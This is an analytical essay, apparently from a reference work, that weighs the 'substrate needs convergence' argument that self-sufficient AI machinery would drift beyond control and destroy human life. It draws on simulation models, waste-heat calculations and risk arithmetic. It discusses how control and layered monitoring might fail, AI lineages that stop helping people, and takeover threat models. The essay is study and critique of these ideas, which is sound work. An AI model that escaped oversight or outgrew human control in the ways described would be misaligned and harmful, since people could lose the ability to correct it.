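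When AI can repair itself, chance can decide the result. In another set of simulations, a larger human population can restore more, so AI gains more by helping people. Early human population growth can therefore raise the aligned share to a safe level, unless AI becomes abundant first. Frequent early AI failures helped people by slowing AI down. From the same starting point, people prospered in a run with five failures in the first human generation and headed for extinction in a run with one. The aligned share reached the safe level within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 runs.

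Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 parameter combinations. In the baseline set, where AI could not repair itself and people could not reward it in normal rounds, selection favoured enough aligned behaviour in only 2.4 per cent of combinations. Adding rewards worth a fifth of normal yield raised this to 36.4 per cent. More favourable ranges for failures, costs, targeting and the required share together raised it to 99.7 per cent. Nobody knows which values are realistic, so these figures are not probabilities of survival.

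They find that human restrictions on which systems may multiply can favour aligned behaviour, but do not guarantee that the behaviour is genuine or that it will last once the restrictions end.

### Limits of the model

Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They note that real AI systems may coordinate, face many different kinds of risk, and spread through the decisions of organisations that the model leaves out. They model human population growth with a simple formula that does not include an economy. They define alignment by a system's behaviour rather than its aims, and the AI in their model does not anticipate selection or try to influence the people who judge it. The frequency of shared failures is especially uncertain because there is no record of events that would have wiped out every copy in a lineage if people had not restored them.

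They also usually assume that AI behaviour adjusts at once to whatever selection favours. In simulations with 50 AI generations to each human one, the typical adjustment took between 12 and 45 human generations, or at least three centuries. It would be faster if training cycles were shorter or if developers deliberately copied the most successful policies. But if the adjustment took centuries, people would have time to notice and change the incentives, so long as they were still able to.

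### Mutualism between people and AI

In ecology, a mutualism is a relationship that benefits both species, such as the one between bees and flowers. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence*, applies the idea to people and AI. People get memory, prediction and physical assistance from AI, and provide it with data, energy, maintenance and legal permission to operate. Chakraborty uses a mathematical model to argue that such a relationship is stable only under suitable governance.

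The model tracks the physical condition, trust and social standing of each person and AI system, and how far each AI has developed. These quantities change in ways that raise an overall score, which rises with safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and room for AI to develop, and falls with conflict. Chakraborty proves that they settle into a single state from any starting point if the forces that limit growth and conflict, including governance, are strong enough compared with the ties of mutual benefit.

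Chakraborty uses "coexistence equilibrium" for any state in which the score has stopped changing, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that people do well. If neither side had any outside support, for example, the only equilibrium would have every quantity at zero, including people's physical condition.

The simulations, which are more informative, use a simpler version of the model with four quantities: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. Of 1,225 starting points, 52.5 per cent led to coexistence, 40.5 per cent to domination by AI, and 7 per cent to a lasting state with little benefit. Starting with more developed AI made domination more likely. On an index of coexistence, the standard case scored 0.991, compared with 0.320 without governance and 0.352 with too much governance. Different starting points led to different outcomes, so the simulated system cannot meet the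 theorem's condition for a single outcome.

In Chakraborty's model, AI always needs people because each side's needs are fixed. The paper leaves changing dependence to future work. The model also has no competing AI lineages, so a system that takes human help and gives nothing back cannot displace one that reciprocates. In a simplified case, strengthening any tie between a person and an AI leaves everyone at least as well off. Lo and Zhao show why that may not last, since a benefit to people in general does not favour the AI lineage that provided it over others, and selection can undo a partnership that is good for both populations.

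### What the models add to the convergence argument

Lo and Zhao's results support the convergence argument on an important point. AI's dependence on people protects them in two ways, because it gives AI lineages a reason to help people and weakens AI when people decline. Self-repair removes both protections without any AI turning against people. This resembles the process in step 4, where parts that favour growth replace parts that serve the original goals. Fully self-sufficient machinery would be far above the self-repair threshold in most versions of the model, unless people could still offer it something worth having.

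The models do not support the claim that the outcome is certain. In both, people flourish under some conditions and lose out under others, and no data show which conditions are closer to reality. Lo and Zhao also reduce everything an AI might do to two kinds of behaviour, and selection in their model acts only on lineages that already exist. If the least aligned lineage in the world still helped people 60 per cent of the time, selection could not push the share below 60 per cent until a less aligned lineage appeared. A singleton that prevented such lineages from arising could keep helping people even though this slowed its own growth. Neither model addresses whether it could prevent them indefinitely, which is again the dispute over control and error correction.

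Lo and Zhao also assume that AI's self-directed activity harms people. In their equations, people would survive alongside AI that never helped them if the greatest harm it could do were smaller than the human population's natural rate of growth. Machinery that stopped depending on people would be lethal only if its own activities did more harm than that, which depends on how they affect the air, water and land that people live on.

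## Whether the physical needs of machines are hostile to human life

Step 7 of the argument is that silicon machines and carbon-based life have fundamentally incompatible physical needs, and step 8 is that self-sustaining machinery has a competitive advantage over life. Petillo spends only a few lines on each in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, pointing out that making silicon wafers takes temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person, and that expanding industry already damages the environment. The introduction to *Substrate Needs Convergence* makes the much stronger claim that a fully self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life is impossible in principle.

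### What bodies and machines need

| | Human body | Running machines | Making machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Overheats fatally within hours in saturated air at 35 °C | Ordinary chips work at 0 to 70 °C, and those for cars at −40 to 125 °C | Silicon melts at 1,414 °C, but chip plants keep their workrooms near 21 °C |
| Oxygen | Needs at least about half the amount in sea-level air | Most electric machines need none, and oxygen helps to corrode them | Most steelworks use it |
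| Water | Needs 2 to 3 litres a day | Some machines need it for cooling, but damp damages circuits | A large chip plant uses tens of millions of litres a day |
| Chemicals | Arsine gas is dangerous at a few parts per million | Many human poisons do no harm, but salt and sulphur gases corrode metal | Chip plants use arsine and hydrofluoric acid in sealed equipment |
| Energy | Uses about 100 watts, from food | One high-end AI chip can draw 700 watts or more | A tonne of aluminium takes about 14,000 kilowatt-hours |

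The physical needs of machines and humans overlap more than step 7 suggests. The deadliest conditions in a chip plant exist inside furnaces and sealed chambers, and the rooms around them would be comfortable for an office worker. A few machine parts depend on moist air. During the Second World War, the carbon brushes in aircraft generators wore out within hours in the dry air at high altitude, because graphite needs water vapour to slide smoothly.

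Ellen lists extreme temperatures, low oxygen, little water and toxic chemicals as the conditions that machinery needs, but the list mixes three ways machines can relate to such conditions. Machines may merely tolerate a condition that kills people, they may work better in it, or making and running them may produce it.

A machine's ability to tolerate conditions that would kill people does not push the environment toward those conditions. A rover can work on Mars, where a person without a spacesuit would die within minutes, but that is no reason for anything to make the Earth more like Mars.

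If machines work better in certain conditions, that does create some pressure to provide those conditions. In 2018 Microsoft sank a steel cylinder holding 855 servers off the Orkney Islands and filled it with dry nitrogen, in which a person would suffocate. After two years it reported that the servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of similar ones on land. The engineers suspected that it had helped to have no oxygen, no moisture and nobody bumping into the equipment. But they got these benefits inside a sealed container, without changing the air outside. Moisture also damages solar panels, and manufacturers protect them with a thin barrier film.

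Changing the whole atmosphere would be far harder. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* (2026), from a series by the physicist Damon Binder, lists at least 7.5 trillion tonnes of carbon in the world's coal, oil and gas. Burning all of it would use up about 20 trillion tonnes of oxygen, less than 2 per cent of what the air contains. The carbon dioxide would do great harm long before anyone ran short of oxygen. Selection also favours drying the air inside a box over drying the planet's air, because drier air everywhere would help a component's rivals too.

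By-products are the serious danger because they accumulate whether or not any machine benefits from them. Mining a tonne of copper means processing about 200 tonnes of rock. The solar power system that Binder designs for rapid growth would contain about 360 million tonnes of lead, nearly four times the known reserves, if it covered all the world's land. Its parts would need to last only a year. Whether the lead ended up in new panels or in the soil would depend on how well the machinery recycled. This danger grows with industrial output, and better recycling or containment can reduce it.

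### Landry's argument from metabolism

Landry gives a more general reason for incompatibility. Anything that acts must take in and use energy, so it has a metabolism of some kind. An aligned AI would have to use its energy in ways that supported both itself and people. Landry infers that two agents become more aligned over time to the extent that they share a metabolism, and less aligned to the extent that they do not. Machinery gets its energy differently from living things and builds itself from a wider range of elements, and Landry expects this to remain true whatever future computers are made of. Landry concludes that the interests of machines and people must diverge, and that no control system could compensate for this.

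Ecology gives reason to doubt the premise. In the 1930s the biologist Georgii Gause grew two species of the single-celled *Paramecium* on the same food, and one drove the other to extinction. When he paired the loser with a third species that fed in a different part of the tube, both survived. Creatures with the same needs often compete the hardest. Plants and animals do well together even though their needs differ. In sunlight, plants take in carbon dioxide and release oxygen, while animals take in oxygen and release carbon dioxide.

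The argument is stronger if it separates conditions from resources. Breathable air is a condition that all animals need and that one animal can use without depriving the others. Farmland is a resource that one user can take from another. Populations that need the same conditions have a common interest in preserving them, but populations that need the same resources compete. Machinery would share few of our conditions but could use much of our land, energy and fresh water. That would be worse for people than if it shared all of our needs or none of them, and it supports Landry's conclusion for as long as the machinery keeps needing more resources.

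Machines also differ from living things in the elements they use. A human body needs around two dozen, while a smartphone contains more than 60, including some that are poisonous. Mining brings the poisonous ones up from rock, where they were mostly harmless. The damage they do then depends on how much escapes and where it goes.

Petillo asked whether anything like the convergence argument would apply to living creatures engineered in a laboratory to do the work of advanced AI. Ellen answered that it would not, or only to a limited extent, but still worried about the consequences of keeping such creatures as slaves. Ellen also thought that the original problem would return if they transferred their minds to machines. Petillo thinks that hybrids, part living and part artificial, move the conflict inside the individual.

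Ellen's answer is reassuring only about the danger from artificial materials, because living populations also crowd one another out when they grow. People and their livestock now account for about 96 per cent of the mass of all mammals, and wild mammals for the other 4 per cent, although all of them breathe the same air and consist of the same elements. Engineered workers that multiplied without limit would need food and land, just as cattle do. They would be less likely than machines to make the air unbreathable, because they would have to breathe it.

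### The waste-heat limit

Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. Pollution controls can keep lead out of a river, but the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Waste heat is therefore the clearest case of a by-product that would eventually become lethal if industry kept growing.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, studied this limit for any technological species, human or otherwise. The world used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022. Dividing by the 8,766 hours in a year gives an average of 20.5 terawatts (trillion watts). Sunlight reaches the Earth at 1,360 watts per square metre, but the planet is a sphere, so the average over its surface is a quarter of that. About 30 per cent reflects back into space. The Earth therefore absorbs

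(1,360 / 4) × 0.7 × 5.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> square metres ≈ 121,000 terawatts

Human energy use is about one six-thousandth of this. If it grows by a fraction *g* each year, it reaches a share *r* of absorbed sunlight after

ln(*r* × 121,000 / 20.5) / ln(1 + *g*) years

At 3 per cent growth, that is about 140 years for 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight and about 290 years for all of it. If the extra heat comes from sources such as nuclear power or fossil fuels, and nothing else about the climate changes, Balbi and Lingam's model gives a warming of

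288 × [(1 + *r*)<sup>1/4</sup> − 1] °C

where 288 is the Earth's present average temperature in kelvins. They use two thresholds. A rapid warming of about 6 °C might be enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and at around 42 °C, water vapour would rise high enough for the planet to start losing its oceans to space. They also cite an earlier estimate that 12 °C could make large regions too hot for people and most other mammals, but think this limit may be too high because it leaves out how species depend on one another.

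| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming | Years at 2 per cent growth | At 3 per cent | At 30 per cent | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.7 °C | 206 | 138 | 16 | 6 |
| 8.6 per cent | 6 °C | 315 | 211 | 24 | 9 |
| 18 per cent | 12 °C | 351 | 235 | 27 | 10 |
| 72 per cent | 42 °C | 422 | 283 | 32 | 12 |
| 100 per cent | 54 °C | 439 | 294 | 33 | 13 |

Energy use has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1800. Even if it grew by only 1 per cent a year, energy use would reach the 42-degree threshold in about 840 years. This agrees with Balbi and Lingam's conclusion that such growth would end habitability in less than 1,000 years.

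The warming figures are probably too low, as Balbi and Lingam acknowledge, because the formula leaves out changes that heat would cause in the atmosphere. One per cent of absorbed sunlight is 2.4 watts per square metre, close to the 2.7 they give for the present effect of human greenhouse gases. Standard estimates of how the climate responds would put the eventual warming nearer 2 °C than 0.7 °C. But this changes the dates only modestly, because exponential growth in heat output soon makes up even a large difference. Similarly, machinery that produced a tenth as much heat per unit of energy would delay the warming by only 78 years at 3 per cent growth.

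Solar power warms the planet less, since the sunlight would arrive anyway. The extra heat comes from dark panels absorbing light that would otherwise have reflected back into space. If the panels were perfectly black and turned all the sunlight they absorbed into usable power, the extra heat would equal 30 per cent of that power.

### How fast industry could grow

Two or three centuries would be plenty of time to notice the problem, so the danger depends largely on whether self-sufficient machinery would grow much faster than industry does now. An economy that could manufacture its own workers, which today's cannot, could turn most of its output into further growth.

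*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast the whole economy could reproduce itself if robots and computer chips replaced human labour and production methods stayed as they were in 2017. The estimate uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others that year. Output could double about once a year, or closer to once every two years without fossil fuels. If half the output went to people instead of further growth, it would double about every 20 months.

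*The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* relaxes the assumption about methods. A solar power system built to reproduce quickly, with thin panels and abundant robot labour, could double in ten days to a month. This limit applies only to the energy supply, and Binder thinks robots and chips, which have longer supply chains, could slow the rest of the economy.

Other estimates are lower. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a standard economic model in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 would raise growth to 30 per cent a year. Robot production doubles about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. Production of humanoid robots is doubling every six months, but from a base of about 16,000 in 2025, and a shortage of precision gears currently limits it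 to roughly 500,000 a year.

*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is Moorhouse's interview with Binder. Someone who reposted it commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. This is fair, because a maximum growth rate does not show that people or machines would choose to reinvest nearly everything. The last two columns of the table also assume that energy use grows as fast as output and that the automated economy starts as large as today's. Binder expects the initial build-out to take several years. Still, if physical output did double every year or two after that, the time to notice and correct by-products would shrink from centuries to a decade or two.

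### Land runs out before heat builds up

Solar-powered machinery would run out of land before its waste heat became the main danger. If Binder's panels covered all the land on Earth, they would produce about 6,000 terawatts, only 5 per cent of the sunlight the planet absorbs. Energy use would reach that level in about 190 years if it grew by 3 per cent a year, or in a little over eight years if it doubled annually. To produce more, the machinery would have to cover the seas, use nuclear power, or bring in sunlight from orbit. Covering all the land would also require 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, more than three times what geologists have identified, so the machinery would need to find more copper or use another material.

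Solar panels that replaced crops would starve people even if they didn't warm the planet or poison anything. Farming occupies about a third of the world's land, and people would go hungry well before panels covered all of it. This danger doesn't depend on silicon's tolerance for extreme conditions, since a plantation of fast-growing trees could displace crops in the same way.

The competitive advantage in step 8 is also easiest to see in the use of land. Most crops store about 1 per cent or less of the sunlight that falls on them, while ordinary solar panels turn more than 20 per cent of it into electricity, so a system that needed only energy from a field would use panels. Machines can also copy a skill in seconds, whereas people take decades to grow up and learn.

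Machines' advantage over simpler life is much less clear. The fastest cyanobacteria (microbes that live by photosynthesis) and microalgae double every couple of hours, using little more than light, air, water and dissolved minerals. Present-day energy systems need about a year just to produce the energy that went into building them. Some microbes live kilometres down in solid rock, and at least one can grow at 122 °C. Step 9 of the argument, in which machinery destroys all biological life, would require the machinery to beat organisms like these in places where it has little reason to go.

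### Whether machines would leave the Earth

Critics of the convergence argument often point out that machines could use the rest of the solar system. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman calls waste heat the hardest of Earth's physical limits to engineer around, and expects it to push industry into space. There is little reason to keep computer chips on Earth, and they could send their results back by radio. The solar system offers about 2 billion times as much energy and room to shed heat as Earth does.

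Shulman estimates that the Earth could sustain the use of 5 or 10 per cent of the sunlight that reaches it, enough for a million watts per person. Five per cent is about 10,000 terawatts. Generating that much power with nuclear reactors would bring the planet almost to Balbi and Lingam's 6-degree threshold. Solar panels would add less heat, but they would have to cover an area larger than all the Earth's land. Even the level of use Shulman considers sustainable would therefore leave little room for living things unless much of the equipment were somewhere else.

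Ellen compares the suggestion that machines would leave Earth to saying that an invasive species in Australia could decide to move to another island. A population of components doesn't decide anything as a whole. Leaving uses resources, so variants that stay will do better on Earth than variants that go. Even if most of the machinery left, some would remain, and Ellen thinks a few decades of its growth would be enough to end human civilisation.

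Ellen is right that life can spread to an attractive new habitat without leaving the old one. Some fish evolved into land animals, but many fish still live in the sea. However, a machine civilisation in space would have strong means of controlling whatever stayed behind, and it would give up very little by leaving the Earth alone. The Earth intercepts only about one part in 2 billion of the Sun's light. The machinery would have to leave a gap in any collectors it placed around the Sun, so that this light still reached the planet, and prevent its own parts from settling here.

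Petillo considers a similar idea, that growth might stop before consuming the last pockets of life, once doing so brought little benefit. He replies that selection acts constantly on every part of the machinery, so a sceptic must explain why some places would stay off limits indefinitely. Because the machinery would give up little by sparing the Earth, even a slight regard for people would be a reason to protect it. But whether that protection lasts depends on whether the machinery can control its own parts.

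### Symbiosis and the protection of cattle

One critic suggested to Ellen that machines and living things might form a symbiosis, a close and lasting association between different kinds of organism, as has happened before in evolution. For example, the mitochondria in most animal cells, which release energy from food, descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell well over a billion years ago. Ellen replied that partnerships between living things are a poor guide to relations between living things and machines, which would separate from the human economy instead of becoming part of it.

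The main obstacle to symbiosis between people and machines is that people might have nothing to supply once machinery could do everything for itself. The difference in materials matters less, because partners in a symbiosis often have very different chemistry, which is why each can supply something the other lacks.

The same critic asked why there are still cows in India, where a Hindu majority has for many centuries declined to eat an animal that it could easily exploit. The critic suggested that a machine civilisation might likewise have a culture that forbade it to exploit the Earth. Ellen replied that a religion about 4,000 years old is young by the standards of human evolution, and that some people in India do slaughter cattle or export them. Cows are also mammals that need nearly the same surroundings as people, who benefit from keeping them. Ellen added that a person who eats meat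 stops growing at adult size, whereas machinery that consumed the living world could keep expanding. Ellen concluded that restraint among machines would have to be practically universal to prevent human extinction.

Another participant offered an economic explanation for the custom. A family without enough land to graze a cow can still own one if the cow is allowed to wander and feed on other people's land, so protecting cows works as a kind of welfare. If so, the restraint survives partly because it is economically useful, which supports Ellen's argument.

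The fate of the aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, fits that view. Hunting and farming eliminated it nearly everywhere except a forest west of Warsaw, where Polish kings protected it, and the last one died in 1627. Cattle, which are useful to people, now number about 1.5 billion.

But the slaughter of some Indian cattle is weak evidence that restraint must be universal. India still has nearly 200 million cattle, because people who break the rule kill only some of the animals and do not multiply as a result. Restraint has to be almost perfect only if violators can grow faster than others can stop them. The critic used the comparison to argue that values can resist material pressures for a long time. The example does show this, but it cannot show that a machine civilisation's values would hold for as long as Ellen's definition of safety requires.

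### The Great Oxidation Event

Life has already changed the atmosphere once through a by-product. The ancestors of today's cyanobacteria evolved a form of photosynthesis that splits water and releases oxygen as waste. For a long time, dissolved iron and volcanic gases absorbed the oxygen about as fast as the microbes produced it. Oxygen began to build up in the air around 2.4 billion years ago, in what geologists call the Great Oxidation Event. Most life until then had lived without oxygen, and the gas was poisonous to many of these organisms.

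The oxygenation of the atmosphere by cyanobacteria is the best precedent for the convergence argument. No organism planned the change, and the cyanobacteria did not need an oxygen-rich atmosphere. They spread because sunlight and water were available almost everywhere, and they released oxygen as waste wherever they grew. The delay is also worrying, because the environment absorbed the oxygen for a long time before it built up and did damage.

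No one knows how many anaerobic species died, because microbes leave few fossils. Many survived, and their descendants still live in mud, in deep rock and in the guts of animals, including our own. Others evolved to tolerate oxygen and then to use it, which released far more energy from food and eventually made animals possible. The oxygen may even have harmed the cyanobacteria themselves. In one theory, it removed methane, a greenhouse gas that had kept the planet warm, and so helped cause a severe ice age.

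Such a change would be harder for people to survive than it was for microbes. An anaerobic bacterium needs only a speck of oxygen-free mud and can reproduce within hours. Eight billion people need breathable air and tens of millions of square kilometres of farmland and pasture, and they could not evolve new lungs within a few centuries. Small groups might live in sealed shelters if they could maintain their own power and food supplies. In Ellen's terms that would still count as avoiding extinction, though hardly anyone would call it a good outcome.

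### Substrate or growth

The cyanobacteria poisoned organisms that shared their basic chemistry, so a disaster like that doesn't require a difference in substrate. Such a difference also isn't enough to cause one. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, an industry using about 170 terawatts, eight times the size of today's, would warm the planet by about 0.1 °C, or perhaps 0.3 °C after the climate had fully responded. Binder's panels could supply that much power from less than half the area of the Sahara. If the machinery contained its poisons and stopped growing at that size, people could live alongside it, even though its chips wouldn't need oxygen and its furnaces would be lethally hot inside.

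Step 7 is therefore too strong as Petillo words it. The conflict is between human life and machinery that keeps growing on Earth. The outcome in step 9 follows only if the earlier steps establish that selection would keep the machinery growing and that nothing could stop it.

The substrate still makes unlimited growth more dangerous. Animals that ruined the air would die of it, which would limit their numbers, but machines would be affected much later. Solar panels lose roughly a third of a per cent of their output for each degree of warming, so the 6 °C that might collapse the world's ecosystems would reduce it by only about 2 per cent. Many industrial chips could keep working on a planet that was losing its oceans. Machines with no concern for people would have some reason to prevent warming, but far too weak a reason to stop in time.

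Deliberate limits could replace that missing brake. Balbi and Lingam describe species that give up growth or move it into space instead of growing until they die out, and mention sunshades as another way to offset the heat. Binder thinks countries would find restraint very hard to maintain, because any country that allowed the robots would become vastly richer than its neighbours within a few years. A singleton would not face this problem because it would have no competitors. Binder also writes that nothing in the machines themselves "needs to prefer an artillery shell to a dinner plate." Landry and Ellen would answer that selection does not depend on what any machine prefers.

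## How certain, how soon and how well proved

Step 9 predicts that self-sustaining machinery will destroy all biological life, whatever values it began with. Landry and Ellen present this as unavoidable, not as a risk that good engineering might reduce. In *The Convergent Dynamic We Missed*, Ellen writes that AGI would "necessarily" come to cause the extinction of all humans. Landry has written that people can already know, with complete certainty, that no present or future technology could keep AGI aligned. "Necessarily" and "inevitably" can mean several things, and each meaning needs different evidence.

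| The outcome is inevitable | Meaning | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Logically | Any description of self-sufficient machinery that stays safe contradicts itself | One consistent description, however impractical |
| Physically | The laws of nature rule such machinery out | A safe design that obeys those laws |
| Over unlimited time | The chance of extinction approaches 100 per cent, however slowly | A risk that falls fast enough |
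| Within a period people care about | Extinction is very likely within, say, 1,000 years | Good evidence that the yearly risk is low |

### Logical and physical impossibility

A commenter on *The Control Problem* asked where the promised logical necessity was. Ellen replied that the argument is about the physical effects of components, not about what machines decide to do. That explains the mechanism but not why it must prevail. Landry has told another critic that the limits on control follow from logic rather than physics, so no amount of computing power could remove them. But we can describe, without contradiction, machinery that learns, keeps its industry at a fixed size and never lets its waste rise above a safe level. If nobody can build it, the reason must be some fact about the world. Ellen wants researchers to check whether the premises are empirically sound as well as whether the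 reasoning is valid, and so seems to accept this point.

Landry has compared his method to Galois theory, a branch of algebra that can be used to show why nobody can divide every angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler. Pierre Wantzel proved this in 1837. The theorem covers only a fixed list of permitted operations, so it doesn't rule out Archimedes' method, which uses a marked ruler. To prove something similar about AI, Landry would need a list that covered everything an engineer or a superintelligence could do. The known theorems about control apply under narrower conditions, which machinery often doesn't have to meet.

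Petillo's shorter argument is that control is impossible because an AI that learns is changing, one that changes is evolving, and nobody can predict or control something that evolves. The last step is too strong. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes being in control in general from being in control of a particular goal, and points out that no entity actively controls all its components all the time. A city cannot predict how its inhabitants will change over a century, but it can keep cholera out of their water. Petillo would have to show that evolving machinery cannot control whether the planet stays habitable.

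### What happens over unlimited time

One reader of Petillo's nine steps guessed that the proofs were correct but relied on infinite time, in which everything possible eventually happens. That principle is false in general. Let *q*<sub>*n*</sub> be the chance that machinery kills everyone in year *n*, given that people have survived until then. The chance that they survive *N* years is

(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *q*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *q*<sub>*N*</sub>)

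If the risk of extinction, *q*, is the same every year, the chance of survival shrinks toward zero over time, so extinction is eventually certain. There is a 50 per cent chance that it happens within about 0.693/*q* years. If the yearly risk is one in 1,000, that is about 693 years, and the chance of extinction in the first century is about 10 per cent. If the yearly risk is one in a million, it is about 693,000 years, and the chance in the first century is about one in 10,000.

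If the yearly risk changes, whether extinction is certain depends on the sum of the yearly risks, *q*<sub>1</sub> + *q*<sub>2</sub> + *q*<sub>3</sub> + … If the sum is infinite, extinction is certain to happen eventually. If it is finite, and no single year is certain to be fatal, people have some chance of surviving forever, and the chance of extinction is at most the sum. In each case below, the risk starts at one in a million.

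| How the yearly risk changes | Chance of extinction eventually | Time until extinction is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Certain | About 693,000 years |
| Falls to a half in year 2, a third in year 3, and so on | Certain | A number of years with about 301,000 digits |
| Falls to a quarter in year 2, a ninth in year 3, and so on | About 1.6 in a million | Never |
| Doubles every 20 years | Certain | About 290 years |

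In the second row, convergence as Ellen defines it is true but of no practical interest, because the slowly brightening Sun will probably make the Earth too hot for people within about a billion years anyway. In the last row, the danger is urgent even though the risk starts just as low. A proof that extinction is certain eventually would therefore give almost no information about when to expect it, and people could not use the proof to choose between policies without knowing how the risk changes.

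Any constant risk becomes certain in the end, including the risk that people destroy themselves without AI. The commenter who had argued with Landry imagined that humanity would die out in 50 years without an aligned superintelligence and in a trillion years with one, so that building it would be the better choice even though it ended in extinction. Petillo answered that the convergence argument can be valid whether or not people destroy themselves first. That is true, but anyone deciding whether to build the machinery needs to compare the two risks.

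### What sets the rate

Petillo says that the argument doesn't rely on infinite time, or on periods too long to matter. Landry expects the near-total extinction of humanity within "the next few hundred years or so", and Ellen has written of decades or centuries. These figures put the claim in the last row of the first table, where the claim matters most. But neither derives the figures from measured quantities, such as how often harmful variants arise, how much advantage they have, or how many the machinery misses.

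Ellen has described failures as building up toward lethality "at some unknown rate". A critic asked why they should build up. Chip factories are full of automated systems that fail, but the failures do not build up until they kill everyone inside, because people and machines detect and correct errors. Ellen replied that the market also removes factories that harm too many of the people they depend on, a check that would not apply to self-sufficient machinery. This is a good reason to expect a higher risk than in today's factories, but it does not support any particular estimate of that risk.

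Landry expects extinction soon mainly because he thinks the machinery's power would grow exponentially. He argues that testing good enough for something whose effects stay in proportion is not nearly enough for something that grows exponentially. The last row of the second table supports him to some extent, because a risk proportional to the size of the machinery would rise as it grew. However, the risk would stop rising for that reason if the machinery stopped growing, and it would fall if the machinery learned to correct its errors faster than it grew. Whether the risk rises or falls depends on step 5, the disputed step.

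Critics have suggested ways to lower the failure rate. One proposed 100 layers of defence, each watching the others and replacing any that fail. The same critic also suggested dividing the AI into 100 parts that must all agree before it acts, and letting only one part learn at a time so that the other 99 can detect a change in its values. If each layer had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a year and the others always repaired it, the chance that all 100 failed in the same year would be one in 10<sup>200</sup>. As with stored copies of data, though, a shared cause of failure limits how low the rate can go. If an error that disabled every layer together occurred on average once in a million years, the median wait for it would be 693,000 years, and adding another 9,900 layers would not lengthen that wait.

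The commenter also suggested that the AI could run 10,000 simulations of 100,000 years each and see whether its defences ever came close to failing. If they never did, and the simulations were accurate, a constant risk of more than about three in a billion per simulated year would be unlikely. Landry answered that theory and practice often differ, and a simulation can't include a danger its designer left out. Real experience would include such dangers, but it accumulates slowly. Even 150 years without a disaster would only make a constant risk above 2 per cent a year unlikely, and at 2 per cent people would have about an even chance of surviving another 34 years. Strong evidence of a very low risk would therefore have to come mostly from models, whose accuracy Landry disputes.

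### Perpetual control and perpetual motion

Ellen compares the hope of keeping self-sufficient machinery safe with the hope of building a perpetual motion machine. Such machinery would be a "perpetual learning machine", which keeps changing itself in response to the world and can run for a very long time. Ellen suggests that if only a tiny fraction of the ways it could change are safe, it will end up on an unsafe path given enough time. A perpetual motion machine stops because it loses energy to its surroundings, whereas a learning machine would keep running but lose its ability to run as its makers intended. Yampolskiy made a similar comparison in 2024, when he described the aim of AI safety as a "perpetual safety device".

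Ellen acknowledges that no machine will run forever, and treats the perpetual learning machine as an idealisation, much as engineers use an ideal heat engine to think about real ones. The idealisation becomes more accurate the longer people need safety to last.

The comparison with perpetual motion has a serious weakness. Perpetual motion is impossible because every machine must conserve energy, but nobody has identified a similar law that makes safety deteriorate. A refrigerator can keep food cold for as long as it has power and somebody repairs it, and machinery could similarly use energy to correct itself. Living things have kept nearly the same genetic code, the rules by which cells translate DNA into proteins, for more than 3 billion years. This example also supports Ellen's argument, because natural selection preserved the code by killing organisms that damaged it. Selection would not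 preserve human safety in this way once machinery no longer needed people.

The number of unsafe paths also matters less than which paths the machinery takes. Most ways of turning a steering wheel would put a car in a ditch, but drivers rarely choose them. A simple model makes the difference clear. Suppose that the machinery starts 20 steps from a lethal limit, and each change moves it one step nearer or one step farther away. If at least half the changes move it nearer, it is certain to reach the limit eventually. If only 40 per cent do, and there is no bound on how far away it can get, the chance that it ever reaches the limit is

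(0.4 / 0.6)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.0003

or about three in 10,000. If it can never be more than 20 steps away, it will reach the limit in the end, after about 50,000 changes on average. With room for 40 steps, the average is about 166 million. Landry and Ellen believe that selection would push the machinery toward the limit more strongly than any controller could push it away. In this model, that means that more than half the changes go the wrong way. The comparison with perpetual motion doesn't establish it.

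### Who has to prove what

Ellen thinks that people who want to build general AI should first show that it can be controlled. Inventors in the Middle Ages could keep testing perpetual motion machines after each failure, but nobody could try again after human extinction. In *What do you mean with ‘alignment is solvable in principle’?* (2025), Ellen complains that researchers usually assert in one sentence that alignment is solvable. Any reasons they give tend to be loose analogies, such as that humans can align with other humans or that engineers have solved other problems that looked impossible. Ellen asks them to define their terms, and offers a minimal definition of alignment as enough control over the AI's changing components to guarantee some high minimum probability that their effects do not cause human extinction.

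The request is reasonable, but critics can make the same one of Landry. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's warning that "you cannot do a thing" is an enormously strong statement, because it covers every approach that anyone will ever think of. People once said it about heavier-than-air flying machines. Yudkowsky later became much more pessimistic about alignment, and in 2022 he published a long list of reasons to expect failure. But he wrote that he was describing what people were on course to do in practice, not what is impossible in principle.

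The two sides are partly arguing about different decisions. Somebody who proposes to build dangerous machinery owes the public good evidence that it is safe, and somebody who asserts that it can never be safe owes readers good evidence for that claim. If neither has the evidence, the question remains open, and people can still decide not to build the machinery in the meantime. An open letter of October 2025 took this approach, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the technology is reliably safe and controllable (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*). Its signatories did not have to agree that superintelligence would never meet that condition.

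Landry, Ellen and Petillo's sequence all go further. *Substrate Needs Convergence* states that "the only way to be safe from AGI is to not build it." According to Ellen, uncontainability alone would support this conclusion, and convergence would strengthen the case by removing the hope that people might be lucky.

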